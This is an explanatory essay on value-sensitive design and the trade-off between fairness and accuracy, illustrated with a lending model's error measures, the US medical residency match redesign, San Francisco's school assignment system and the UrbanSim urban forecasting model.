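# Value-Sensitive Design and the Weighing of Fairness against Accuracy

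## Value-sensitive design and the measures of a predictive model

Value-sensitive design is a method for building technology around what matters to the people it affects. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have developed it since the mid-1990s, and designers have used it on web browsers, implanted heart devices and planning software for cities. Designers who follow it consider people's values from early in a project until its end, and they include everyone the system affects, even people who will never use it.

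Predictive models are a hard case for value-sensitive design. A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown fact about a case from recorded data, often as a score, such as how likely a borrower is to default or a patient to need more care. Its mistakes often fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. Developers can narrow this gap, but the model then commonly gets fewer predictions right overall. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) notes this pattern across earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Someone therefore has to decide how many correct predictions to give up for a narrower gap, which raises the questions of who should decide and how.

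### How the method works

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) uses the word "value" for whatever people consider important in life, and concentrates on ethical and moral matters. An earlier account by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, was broader and counted morning tea and nice manners as values alongside clean air. It too gave most of its attention to values with ethical import, and it listed thirteen that designers often encounter, including privacy, trust and freedom from bias. This approach treats freedom from bias as a test of a system's quality, alongside reliability, efficiency and correctness.

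Designers who use the method distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. If hospital staff can open a medical record system and patients can't, the doctors and nurses who write and read the notes are direct stakeholders, as is the insurance company that bills from them. The patient is an indirect stakeholder, but arguably has the most at risk. UW Pressbooks' *Methods*, a teaching text from the University of Washington, explains that an error in the record can lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment, and a data breach can expose the patient's private life. People can also change roles. A doctor who falls ill becomes an indirect stakeholder, and patients become direct stakeholders when the hospital lets them log in.

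Friedman and colleagues complained that designers of record systems often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. Designers can't easily decide which indirect stakeholders to consider, since a large system might affect almost anybody. Friedman and colleagues' rule of thumb is to prioritize people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat. With predictive models, the person being scored is usually an indirect stakeholder, as when a loan officer uses an applicant's score to decide whether to approve a loan.

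Value-sensitive design consists of three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the system affects and how, which values are at stake, and what those values mean. For the record system, they would need a definition of privacy precise enough to test, such as a person's right to determine what others may learn about them. In an empirical investigation, researchers use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to find out what patients and nurses care about, how they rank conflicting values, and whether they act as they say they do. In a technical investigation, designers study the technology itself. They might check whether the record system lets any clerk open any file, and then work out how to build one that doesn't.

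Designers repeat these investigations in cycles, and the results of one can force changes in another. For example, an early project studied browser cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize returning visitors. Friedman and colleagues began with the concept of informed consent and defined five criteria for it: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then evaluated five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer releases against these criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default and told users nothing about the harms or benefits of a particular one. The team redesigned the Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that showed each cookie as a site set it. Evaluations during the redesign revealed a problem the five criteria had missed. People who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention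 and answer automatically, which makes their consent much less meaningful. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a design that supports one value sometimes directly hinders another. They advise designers to treat such a tension as a constraint on the design, and not to assume from the start that one value must lose. When values do conflict directly, they prescribe "a good deal of discussion among the stakeholders". They also have techniques for narrowing the options, such as ruling out any design that even a few people strongly oppose. But they list the resolution of value tensions among the areas where the method still needs innovation. A designer who follows the method will know whom to consult and what to ask, but not how much accuracy a given gain in fairness is worth.

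### The four outcomes and the error measures

Developers build a predictive model from past cases. Each case carries a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The model uses patterns in those cases to give each new case a score. The lender then picks a threshold and flags each applicant whose score is above it.

That choice already involves a judgment about which mistakes matter. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, show that if wrongly flagging someone is as bad as wrongly passing them, the best rule is to flag everyone whose chance of the outcome exceeds one half, which makes the fewest mistakes. If wrongly flagging someone is much worse, the threshold should be higher.

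Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants, lends to all of them regardless of score, and waits to see who repays. It has to lend to them all because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, point out the same gap in bail decisions, where outcomes exist only for the defendants whom a court released. The model looks for defaulters, so "positive" here means default.

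| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 true positives | 10 false positives | 30 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 60 true negatives | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Every measure in common use comes from dividing some of these cells by others.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all cases the model classifies correctly | (20 + 60) / 100 | 80% |
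| Base rate: share of the group with the outcome | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Share flagged | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| False positive rate: among people without the outcome, the share wrongly flagged | 10 / 70 | 14.3% |
| False discovery rate: among people flagged, the share wrongly flagged | 10 / 30 | 33.3% |
| False positive share: among everyone in the group, the share wrongly flagged | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| False negative rate: among people with the outcome, the share the model misses | 10 / 30 | 33.3% |
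| False omission rate: among people not flagged, the share who have the outcome | 10 / 70 | 14.3% |

The table includes ten people who repaid but whom the lender would have refused had it acted on the scores. The false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share all count these ten people but divide by different totals, so they matter to different people. An applicant who knows she would repay cares about the false positive rate, the one-in-seven chance that the lender refuses someone like her. A man who has already been refused cares about the false discovery rate, the one-in-three chance that a refusal is wrong. Someone who has yet to apply, and can't prove they would repay, may care most about the false positive share, the one-in-ten chance that any member of the group is wrongly refused.

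The remaining figures help such people less. The share flagged shows how readily the lender refuses people in general, and the base rate shows how much of that caution is due to other people's defaults. Accuracy measures how often the model is right about everyone, without separating the mistakes that harm these applicants from those that cost the lender money. Statistics notes from Carnegie Mellon University show how these mistakes combine. The overall error rate is an average of the false positive and false negative rates, weighted by how many people repaid and how many defaulted. For this lender, errors on 14.3% of the 70 who repaid and 33.3% of the 30 who defaulted add up to 20 in 100.

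A useless model can also have high accuracy. A model that flagged nobody would score 70% on these applicants, and the rarer the outcome, the higher such a model would score. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that always predicts that a person will not die in traffic next year. It is almost always right, but it contains no information about anyone's risk.

Which errors matter depends on what a flag does to a person. Rodolfa and colleagues separate punitive uses from assistive ones. If a flag means jail or a refused loan, the people harmed are the false positives. If it means a food subsidy, the false negative rate matters most, because the people harmed are families in need whom the program missed. Choosing a measure therefore starts with identifying who is affected, and the value-sensitive designer's list of who gains and who suffers from a system is a sensible place to look.

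A fairness measure compares one of these figures across groups, but groups that are equal on one measure can be very unequal on another. Rodolfa and colleagues illustrate this with two invented groups. Group A has 1,000 people. The courts jail 100 of them, 10 wrongly, and the 900 left free are all guilty. Group B has 3,000 people. The courts jail 300 of them, 30 wrongly, and the 2,700 left free are all innocent. In both groups the false positive share is 1% and the false discovery rate is 10%. But group A has only ten innocent people and all of them are in jail, so its false positive rate is 100%, compared with 1.1% in group B.

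The numbers are extreme on purpose, but the reason behind them is general:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For the lender, that is 14.3% × 70% = 10%. If two groups have different base rates, the bracket differs between them, so the other two terms can't both be equal across the groups unless the model produces no false positives. A developer who equalizes one is therefore choosing to leave the other unequal.

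People who agree on a fairness measure must still decide how much accuracy to give up to improve it. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of models. The best performer has a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75 of every 100 people it flags have the outcome, and one group's false discovery rate is 1.3 times the other's. Precision falls to 0.73 at a ratio of 1.2, 0.70 at 1.1, and 0.64 at full equality. The first step toward equality loses two correct flags per hundred, and the last loses six. These figures alone don't determine which model to choose. The chapter advises data scientists and stakeholders to discuss the choice, which is close to what value-sensitive design would recommend, and that approach would offer little further guidance.

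The way a problem is framed can make the trade-off between fairness and accuracy look worse than it is. In one of Rodolfa and colleagues' own projects, a program had room for 150 people, and the model's top 150 showed large gaps in false discovery rate by age and race. Among the top 1,000 the gaps shrank, with relatively little loss of precision. This suggested having the model pick the 1,000 people at highest risk and then drawing 150 of them at random. Precision fell somewhat, but far less than the original list of 150 would have suggested. In retrospect, value-sensitive design would treat the tension between fairness and precision here as a constraint on the design.

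### Values and the numbers that stand in for them

A fairness measure, such as the gap between two groups' false positive rates, is a number that somebody chose to represent the value of fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes the measure from the value with tools from the social sciences, where researchers often infer things they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, from things they can, such as income. Fairness is a harder case than socioeconomic status because people disagree about what it is. According to Jacobs and Wallach, two analysts who argue over false positive rates and false discovery rates hold different ideas of fairness, so their dispute is about values rather than statistics. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue openly about the values, since putting such disputes in mathematical terms makes them less accessible to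 the stakeholders whom a system is most likely to affect.

A measure can also fail to capture the idea behind it. Most fairness measures represent equality, according to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), yet one that the paper examines tolerates severe discrimination against a few people if their share of the population is small. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that nobody should use an invalid measurement, however reliable or convenient it may be. That rule is probably too strict to follow literally, since Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as a matter of degree, but it does explain why the conceptual investigation should come before choosing a measure.

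Accuracy has the same weakness, and people notice it less. The 80% in the lender's table is the share of cases in which the model's prediction agrees with the label. For loans, the label is close to the fact the lender cares about, but elsewhere it may not be. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a firm that wants to predict how good an employee will be and, having no direct measure of that, trains its model on performance reviews, which are often discriminatory. If the firm also uses such reviews to check the model's fairness, the model can pass because the fairness measure has inherited the label's bias.

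Many American health care models that choose patients for extra care predict patients' costs, on the assumption that those who cost the most need the most. Such a model might predict costs very well but misjudge need, because costs reflect access to care as well as illness. Jacobs and Wallach recount an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, and that only 18% of the patients one model picked out were Black.

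In simulations, researchers know the true outcomes, so they can compare a model's accuracy against the label with its accuracy against the truth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) does this for calibration, which requires that among cases with a score of 0.3, three in ten have the outcome. As the bias in the label grew, the model stayed calibrated to the biased label but became less and less calibrated to the true outcome. A developer who had only the label would not have noticed the problem. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels for a disadvantaged group consistently worsened a model's performance for that group and had a weaker effect on the advantaged one. Even when label bias was fairly weak, the disadvantaged group could be better off if developers left it out of the training data altogether.

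If the labels are biased, removing bias from a model's predictions moves them away from the labels, so measured accuracy falls even if the predictions have become truer. Defrance and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 856 students that had both people's guesses about how each student would do at school and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses and applied various fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

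This is one small dataset, and the authors acknowledge that some bias probably remains in the actual results too. They also say that data with two labels are rare. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports the same pattern from earlier work in which researchers simulated fair labels for the test data, so the finding has some support. But this evidence concerns cases where the label is biased in a known way, so a developer can't use it to assume that every loss of accuracy is an illusion.

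Most developers have a single label and no way to check it. Defrance and colleagues ran ten fairness methods on large sets of American census data under that condition. Performance generally fell as they tightened the limit on unfairness, by an amount that depended heavily on the method. On a task with 1.1 million records, an ordinary model ranked a random person with the outcome above a random person without it 81.2% of the time. One method, which adds a penalty for unfairness during training, lost no performance at any limit they set. Another dropped to between 65% and 71%, partly because it was designed for yes-or-no decisions and the test used scores. A developer who had tried only the second method would have greatly overstated to stakeholders how much performance they had to give up.

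But better tools don't fix a bad label. Barocas and colleagues write that if people can't agree on an adequate outcome to predict, it may be right to stop using this kind of model for the task.

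## Matching doctors to hospitals and children to schools

A predictive model can be unfair because its label is wrong or because its mistakes fall mostly on one group. A system that makes no predictions can also be unfair, even if it follows its instructions perfectly. The program that assigns new American doctors to hospitals uses ranked lists of preferences, as did the one that assigned children to San Francisco's public schools. Economists can prove a good deal about the results of such procedures. Both programs did what their designers had specified, but people still complained that they were unfair.

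### Bias as a separate test

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum laid the groundwork for how value-sensitive design treats fairness. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a report on a workshop that used the same framework, explains that a system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

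The definition requires bias to be both systematic and unfair. A loan program that prints the wrong date on every letter makes a systematic error, but nobody loses a loan because of it. A single typing error might cause one applicant to be unfairly denied a loan, but it isn't bias unless the system keeps making it. The definition leaves open which grounds are unreasonable, so it can't settle a dispute between two fairness measures like the one over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.

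The framework sorts bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build a system, and it can be unintentional. Designers have unknowingly written software that suits men better than women. Technical bias comes from design decisions. Punch-card voting machines in the United States had such complicated written directions that less educated voters were more likely to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because the users or their values have changed. American educational software often rewards competition, which disadvantages students from cultures that prize cooperation.

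Friedman and Nissenbaum share the view in value-sensitive design that computer systems should be judged on freedom from bias as well as on reliability, accuracy and efficiency. The workshop report adds that complete freedom from bias may be impossible, as complete reliability may be, but that designers should still have to meet a reasonable standard or face a charge of negligence. A system can therefore pass the technical tests and still fail on bias, as in Friedman and Nissenbaum's example of matching new doctors to hospitals.

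### The residency match

New doctors in the United States train in hospitals as residents. Since the early 1950s a clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program, has assigned most of them to their posts. Before that, hospitals competed by hiring students earlier and earlier. The economist Alvin Roth (1984), in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, recounts that by 1944 hospitals were appointing students two years before the work began. Medical schools stopped this by withholding information about students until an agreed date, but hospitals then gave students less and less time to answer offers. Students had ten days in 1945, and in 1949 the American Hospital Association rejected a twelve-hour limit as too long.

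The clearinghouse replaced the telegrams and phone calls with ranked lists. Students and hospitals rank each other, and a procedure turns the rankings into assignments. Here is an example adapted from Roth's, with one post at each hospital.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Mercy | Valley |
| Ben | Mercy | Valley | City |
| Cara | City | Mercy | Valley |
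| City Hospital | Ben | Cara | Ana |
| Mercy Hospital | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| Valley Hospital | Cara | Ben | Ana |

The organizers' first plan began by matching students and hospitals that ranked each other first. It then matched students with their first-choice hospital if that hospital ranked them second, and so on down the lists. In the example, no student and hospital rank each other first. At the next step, Ben gets Mercy and Cara gets City, which leaves Ana at Valley, her last choice, even though Mercy ranked her first. If she had falsely ranked Mercy first, she would have got it immediately. Roth describes in *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* (2003) how W. Hardy Hendren, then a Harvard medical student, organized a committee against the plan. The organizers adopted the students' alternative before the first real match.

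Under the first plan, Ana and Mercy would both rather have each other than what they got. Economists call such a result unstable, and it gives people a reason to go around the system. A matching is stable if no student and hospital are in this position. Several regions of Britain's National Health Service used procedures much like the first American plan, and all of them failed, while procedures that produced stable matchings lasted. Stability is therefore the closest thing the match has to a standard of correctness.

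The replacement procedure works as if hospitals made offers, starting at the top of their lists. Each student keeps the best offer so far and refuses the others, and a refused hospital makes an offer to the next student on its list. When no hospital has another offer to make, the offers still held become final. In the example, City makes an offer to Ben, Mercy to Ana and Valley to Cara. Each student has only one offer and keeps it, so the match ends after one round. Every hospital gets its first choice, while Ana gets her second choice and Ben and Cara get their third.

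Now suppose the students apply and each hospital keeps its best applicant so far. Ana and Cara apply to City, and Ben applies to Mercy. City prefers Cara and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to Mercy, which prefers her to Ben and drops him. Ben applies to Valley, which has a vacancy. Cara now has her first choice, and Ana and Ben have their second choices. City and Valley have each gone from their first choice to their second.

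Both results are stable and come from the same lists. Gale and Shapley showed in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962) that when everyone has a strict ranking, the side that proposes gets its best stable result. Roth proved that the resident match was equivalent to the version in which hospitals propose. Among all stable matchings, it therefore gave each hospital its best students and each student their worst hospital.

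The hospital-proposing version also gave some students a reason to misstate their preferences. If Ben leaves City, his third choice, off his list, City makes an offer to Cara, she drops Valley, and Valley, his second choice, makes an offer to Ben. But if he lists only Mercy, he ends up with no post. He can't tell whether shortening his list will help or hurt him without seeing everyone else's list. The program nevertheless told students in its literature that an honest list was always best.

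The procedure worked as designed, and it systematically favored hospitals over students. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, this was bias if there was no reasonable ground for favoring hospitals. According to Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, defenders of the match saw the procedure as a natural outgrowth of ordinary recruitment, in which hospitals had always made the offers. That explains the origin of the preference but does not justify it, and it closely fits the definition of preexisting bias.

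A better defense was based on patients' interests. Roth quotes a 1981 letter by two doctors, Sudarshan and Zisook, who argued that rural and inner-city hospitals were already short of staff and that a procedure favoring students would make the shortage worse. If they were right, this would have been a serious value tension, with patients as the indirect stakeholders. But Roth showed that when all rankings are strict, every stable matching fills the same posts and leaves the same students without one. Changing who proposes only changes which students go where, so those hospitals would have had just as many doctors.

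The program also published an analysis of its 1986 results, *From the President*, which found no support for the claim that hospitals got their preferred residents more often than students got their preferred hospitals. But the students were asking how they would have done under the other procedure, which that comparison doesn't address. The program's own 1979 directory contained an example with four hospitals and eight applicants that, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *1979 NRMP Matching Example*, clearly demonstrates the disadvantage to students. In the program's defense, Roth points out that the match forces everyone to give a strict ranking, and if hospitals or students are actually indifferent between some options, there may be no stable matching that all students prefer and all hospitals like less.

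Couples had a different problem, because a procedure that places people one at a time can't arrange two posts in the same area. When the match began, the vast majority of American medical graduates were men, but as more graduates married each other, more applicants needed this. The problem fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's idea of emergent bias, since it arose from a change in the match's users and not from any intent to work against couples.

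The organizers responded by letting couples rank pairs of posts, but this undermines the guarantee of stability. Suppose students propose, and City rejects Dan so that it can hold Ana's application. Ana's husband then loses his place at Mercy to a stronger applicant, so the couple moves on to the next pair on its list. Ana withdraws from City, which now has an empty place it could have given Dan. With couples in the market, a stable matching may not exist, though the organizers had found one every year since at least the mid-1970s. In 1996, 912 of the 1,008 applicants in couples got posts, or about 90%, close to the 92.5% for graduating American students. These figures don't show how far down their lists the couples had to go to stay together.

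### How much the redesign changed

In 1995 the advantage that the match gave hospitals became a public controversy. The American Medical Student Association and the consumer group Public Citizen demanded a new procedure or more honest advice to applicants. The program's board commissioned Roth and Elliott Peranson, whose company specialized in matching services, to design a new procedure. Their paper *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999) describes the goal as producing stable matchings that favor applicants as much as possible within the constraints of the medical market.

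Roth and Peranson's procedure brings applicants in one at a time. Each applies to hospitals in order of preference until one has a vacancy or prefers them to someone it already holds, and anyone who loses a place starts applying again. If one member of a couple loses a place, the other withdraws too, and the procedure later checks whether anyone would prefer the vacated post. Since the order of these steps can affect the result, Roth and Peranson tried different orders on past data. They chose to bring couples in last because this caused the fewest endless loops and didn't change the prospects of couples or single applicants.

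Roth and Peranson (1999) then ran the old and new procedures on the lists submitted in five earlier matches and reported these results for applicants.

| Year | Applicants | Different result | Better off under new procedure | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

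Over the five years, the new procedure would have changed the result for 91 of about 111,000 applicants, and 52 of those 91 would have moved by a single place on their lists. Some would have done worse because of linked posts. An applicant who moves up to her first choice may need an extra first-year post, and taking it can leave someone else with a worse match.

The effect is small because doctors can attend only a limited number of interviews. In simulated markets with more than 10,000 applicants who each rank 15 hospitals, the choice of who proposes affects fewer than one applicant in a thousand, even when people's tastes are unrelated. If everyone could interview everywhere, the share of applicants affected would grow with the size of the market. Students may have misreported their preferences in the old match, which could hide the difference in the lists they submitted. The simulations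 help to address this problem because the simulated applicants' true preferences are known, and the difference is still tiny.

Roth and Peranson warn that harm isn't necessarily small just because few people are affected. A hospital may hardly care whether it gets its seventh or its seventeenth choice, but a doctor may care a great deal about whether she lives in Seattle or Miami. That argument helped persuade the board, which voted unanimously for the new procedure in 1997 and used it from 1998. The match still uses it, according to *Early vs Single Match* (2024), a study of placements in obstetrics and gynecology. Judging by the numbers, the original bias seems to have been mild, but removing it had almost no drawbacks. The new procedure kept the results stable, so nobody had to trade correctness for fairness.

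### San Francisco's schools

San Francisco's school district adopted a matching procedure in 2011 to make its schools less segregated. In 2018, after the schools became more segregated, the Board of Education voted to replace it. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, explicitly used value-sensitive design to find out what had gone wrong. They identified the intended values from the district's policy documents and studied economists' reasons for expecting the procedure to support those values. Then they interviewed 13 parents, analyzed 128 Reddit posts by people who had used the system, and examined the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017.

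The researchers grouped the district's goals into four values: transparency, predictability, and simplicity; equity and diversity; good schools; and community and continuity. They left a detailed analysis of the families' own values to later work. The question of whose values count also arises with UrbanSim, a model that forecasts city growth, because its sponsors set some of its values.

Families could rank as many schools as they liked. Elementary schools gave priority first to siblings of current students and then to children from the neighborhoods with the lowest test scores. The district used a variant of top trading cycles. In the standard version, every child points to their favorite school and every school points to the child with the highest priority there. Following these pointers always leads to a loop. Each child in the loop gets the school they are pointing to, and the remaining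 children point again.

Top trading cycles guarantees an efficient result, meaning that no child could get a school they prefer without another child getting one they like less. It is also strategy-proof, so no family can gain by misstating its preferences. The result need not be stable, so a child can miss out on a school that admits someone with lower priority. But only the families' preferences count, just as the medical students had wanted only theirs to count.

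Strategy-proofness protects families only if they know about it and believe it. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the procedure. Most people called it "the lottery", and many thought it was mostly or entirely random, though chance only broke ties. Some people told one parent to list as many schools as possible, while others told her that listing just two would improve her chances. The second piece of advice was wrong, and a family that followed it gave up options without improving its chances. Parents also had to research 72 elementary programs, which one parent compared to a full-time job.

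Robertson and colleagues suspect that privileged families did more strategizing, partly because families without neighborhood priority ranked 11.6 schools on average and families with it ranked 5.5. White families ranked 16.5. These figures are weak evidence of strategizing, because a long list is sensible and honest under a strategy-proof procedure, and families with priority needed one less. The researchers note that the gap may reflect the confidence of families with priority, or a difference in how much time people had to research schools.

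By the procedure's own standard, disadvantaged families did extremely well, since 96% of children with neighborhood priority were assigned their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But the average child with priority enrolled in a school where 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% for other children. The priority did help, since the figure for their average neighborhood school was 31.6%. The gap remained because the procedure could only assign children to schools their families had asked for, and those requests depended on which schools the families could use. One mother without a car couldn't see herself getting a kindergartner with special needs up a three-block hill in the rain. A Black parents' council warned that Black students still met racism in racially diverse classrooms.

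Families' preferences were also divided by race and income. The procedure satisfied those preferences efficiently, so it reproduced the division in the schools. The first-choice rate therefore did not measure what the district cared about, much as a health care model can predict patients' costs accurately but misestimate how ill they are.

The district's values also conflicted. Parents who lived near popular schools often couldn't get their children in, and some wanted a return to neighborhood assignment. But 54% of kindergarten applicants for 2013–14 hadn't listed their neighborhood school, and about three-quarters of the children with priority in 2017 enrolled outside the low-scoring areas. Guaranteeing places to neighbors would have taken the choice of a school elsewhere away from many of these families.

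All 12 parents who filled in the study's demographic survey lived in households with at least one bachelor's degree, and none identified as Black. Robertson and colleagues say they can't conclusively explain why preferences were segregated. They didn't compare the district with a similar one that kept a different system, so it's hard to say how much of the rise in segregation the procedure caused. Many schools did, however, end up more segregated than their surrounding neighborhoods.

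Their recommendations include publishing the odds of admission, making appeals easier, and letting families state what they need, such as a language program or a short journey, instead of only ranking schools. But they doubt that better design would be enough. Some people think equity means giving disadvantaged children good schools where they already live, which no method of distributing the existing places can do. A designer who asks stakeholders what they value may find that some want a different policy rather than a better algorithm.

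### Is accuracy a value?

Friedman and Nissenbaum grouped accuracy with freedom from bias, but of the two, value-sensitive design's list of thirteen values includes only freedom from bias. This suggests that accuracy is only a technical virtue that serves the system's purpose, while fairness matters in itself. If so, a designer who has to choose between them might think fairness should always come first.

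Accuracy may be only a means, but it can still matter a great deal. An accurate answer to the wrong question helps nobody, and a system with a bad purpose does more harm when it is accurate. But if a lender's accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, three more applicants in every hundred get the wrong decision. Some may be people who would have repaid and now can't get a loan, and others may be people who take on a debt they can't afford. Human welfare is one of the thirteen values, so these errors are also a moral matter.

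Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias also can't replace a test of accuracy. Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant. Every group would have the same false positive rate, and since no group would systematically do worse than another, the definition wouldn't count the lender as biased. The coin is still a terrible way to decide who gets a loan, because it is inaccurate and would refuse half of the people in every group who would have repaid.

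Someone could go further and argue that accuracy matters for its own sake. A woman whom a lender wrongly refuses might get the same loan from another bank an hour later. She loses almost nothing, but may still reasonably object that the first lender misjudged her. Her complaint could be about accuracy or about respect, and the list of thirteen values doesn't settle which.

The designer doesn't need to resolve this in practice, and can go on asking whom each kind of error harms. Asking this also helps the designer spot changes that improve a fairness measure without helping anyone. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 10% in another. It could close the gap by refusing more creditworthy people in the second group until both rates were 20%. The first group would be no better off, and more people in the second would lose loans they would have repaid.

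## UrbanSim, a forecasting model of city growth

UrbanSim is a program that forecasts city growth. Unlike San Francisco's school assignment, it makes predictions, which can turn out to be wrong. Planners deciding whether to build a rail line or a freeway need such forecasts, often for 20 years ahead or more, and people who want opposite decisions will argue from the same forecast. Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and others at the University of Washington developed UrbanSim, and Borning, Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn explicitly applied value-sensitive design to it. The project used one set of procedures to make the program fair to opposing groups and another to find out how accurate it was.

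### How the model makes a forecast

A planner gives UrbanSim a scenario, a package of policies and investments such as a new freeway combined with a limit on where the city may expand. The model also needs detailed data on the region in a starting year, including its households, jobs, buildings and land prices. *Assessing uncertainty in urban simulations using Bayesian melding* (Ševčíková, Raftery and Waddell, 2007) describes a version that divides the region into cells 150 meters square. UrbanSim takes forecasts of the region's total population and jobs from outside sources and predicts where in the region those people and jobs will go.

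UrbanSim forecasts growth one year at a time. It adds or removes households and jobs to match totals supplied from outside the model, and picks some existing ones to move. It places the new and moving ones using statistical models of how families and employers choose locations. Then it updates land prices and simulates what developers build, and the next year starts from the result. A separate travel model estimates journey times, which affect where people want to live and work. The version that Ševčíková and colleagues tested needs more than a thousand estimated inputs.

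The raw output is too detailed for a public meeting, so the program condenses it into indicators. Each indicator measures one feature of the region, such as the acres of farmland and countryside lost each year or the share of trips made by car. Most people will never look at the raw output, so whoever chooses the indicators largely decides which consequences the public will argue about.

### Whose values shape the model

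In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn count the staff and elected officials of regional planning organizations as UrbanSim's direct stakeholders. Its indirect stakeholders include businesses, advocacy groups and everyone who lives or works in the region. The list could be extended almost indefinitely, since land use affects greenhouse gas emissions, which affect everyone on Earth and future generations. The team had to limit it according to how strongly people were affected.

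The people affected by UrbanSim want very different things, such as open space, room for business, affordable housing, short commutes and strong property rights. To avoid confusing those wishes with its own aims, the UrbanSim team used value source analysis, in which designers sort the values in a project by whose they are. In their survey of value-sensitive design, Friedman and colleagues describe explicitly supported project values as those the team commits to and can later use to judge the system. Designer values are what the individual designers care about, and stakeholder values are what the people affected care about. A designer who doesn't separate these might unknowingly build a personal opinion into the system, or treat one group's wishes as the goal of the whole project.

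The UrbanSim team committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. Fairness meant freedom from bias, including bias toward one form of transport or one policy. Accountability meant people should be able to check whether the simulation reflects their values, judge its validity and decide how much to trust it. Democracy meant the model should support public debate without favoring or ruling out anyone's values in advance. The project therefore kept both walkable neighborhoods and property rights on its list of stakeholder values and took no side between them.

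The analysis also exposed a tension inside the team. The designers leaned toward protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat environmental values even-handedly alongside others, such as economic development. The team responded with regular design reviews to make sure the project's values got enough attention. Friedman and colleagues' survey gives no example of a decision that the reviews changed, so they may have been an effective safeguard or mostly a reminder of those values.

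Even-handedness also affected the model's internal design. A fairly coarse map is enough to simulate driving, but walking trips are short and need a much finer one. Without it, the forecast couldn't show how a pedestrian-friendly plan would help people on foot, and the plan would look worse than it was when compared with a new freeway. Friedman and colleagues explain that the team decided both fairness and democracy required the model to answer questions about walking, even though this made the simulation harder to build. The team also had the program store its results in a database so that programmers could add an indicator without rewriting the model.

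Borning and colleagues acknowledge that their project values met little opposition, since hardly anyone would ask for a biased simulation or less accountability. They leave conflicts between stakeholders to a legitimate and democratic political process outside the program, and they say that UrbanSim could not repair a fundamentally flawed one. This division of labor is reasonable, but it means that value source analysis doesn't settle whether a city should prefer open space or cheap housing, and only helps keep the designers from settling that question by accident.

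### Choosing and explaining the indicators

The UrbanSim team wanted to let groups argue for their own views without making people distrust the program. Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) describe this in *Informing public deliberation* as balancing fairness against presenting diverse advocacy positions. The team began with technical documentation. Each indicator has a page with its definition, advice on interpreting it, and the code that calculates it.

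Friedman, Borning and colleagues (2008), in *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, then gave organizations separate pages to explain which indicators matter and why. They followed the precedent of Washington State's voter pamphlet, which prints an official description of each ballot measure next to arguments for and against it. The first partner organizations were an environmental group, a county government and an association of realtors.

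Northwest Environment Watch, an environmental group, wrote about sprawl and pointed readers to population density and the share of people living in compact neighborhoods. King County linked its land use indicators to the outcomes its adopted policies called for. The Washington Association of Realtors wanted plenty of housing, so it pointed readers to figures such as the number of households and the acres of vacant buildable land. A plan that banned building outside the existing city could do well on the environmental group's indicators and badly on the realtors'.

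The researchers wrote the first drafts from each organization's published material, and the organizations then edited them or asked for changes. The researchers preferred partners that had already published their views because this made the work easier, but the preference also favored groups with the staff and money to publish. The researchers recognized that they might later have to seek out other groups and give them more help.

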